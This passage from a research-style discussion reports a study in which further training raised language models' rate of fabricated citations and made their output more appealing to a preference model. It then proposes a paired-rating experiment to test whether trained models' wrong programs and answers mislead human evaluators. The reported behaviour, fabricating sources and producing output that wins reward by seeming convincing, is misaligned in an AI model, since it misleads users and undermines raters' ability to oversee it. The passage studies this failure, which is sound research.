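Fabricating citations is a plausible example of a habit that training could reward. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) found a fabrication rate of 4.8% in base models and 56.7% after further training. He also built a preference model that was given only surface features of the citations, not whether the sources existed. It preferred the further-trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. A hurried rater might do the same, but the comparison involved no human raters.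 Naboulsi does not claim that the models were deceptive and notes that they may have been following instructions to cite sources.

### What a paired version would need

Wen and colleagues' study can't provide a choice curve, because nobody chose between two outputs and the analysis treated every output as simply right or wrong. A paired version of the programming task could work like this:

1. For each problem, sample programs from the model before and after training, and form pairs from each version in which one program passes more hidden tests than the other.
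2. Sort the pairs into bands by the difference in tests passed. The hidden tests must not overlap with those used for the reward.
3. Show each pair in both orders, to different people. Mix the two versions' pairs together, and allow enough time to examine two programs.
4. Fit a choice curve to each version's pairs, and check for bands where accuracy is below 50%.

A second set of pairs could isolate the effect of the wrong programs. Each pair would combine a correct program with a wrong one from either the earlier or the trained model. The correct programs would be the same in both conditions, and the wrong programs would be matched for the number of tests they pass. If raters are less accurate when the wrong program comes from the trained model, that model's wrong programs must be more convincing or harder to judge. Accuracy below 50% would favour the explanation that they are more convincing.

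In the reading task, an answer is either right or wrong, so every pair with one right and one wrong answer has the same quality gap. To plot accuracy against the gap, an expert panel would have to grade something finer, such as how well the passage supports each argument. Seeing arguments for both answers might help evaluators spot a false one, so accuracy could differ from the single-output results even with the same model and evaluators.

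The main obstacle is rating time. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 75% to 65% within one band requires about 330 pairs from each version. At 20 minutes per pair of programs, four bands would take about 880 hours, nearly six times the 150 hours that Wen and colleagues' evaluations took.
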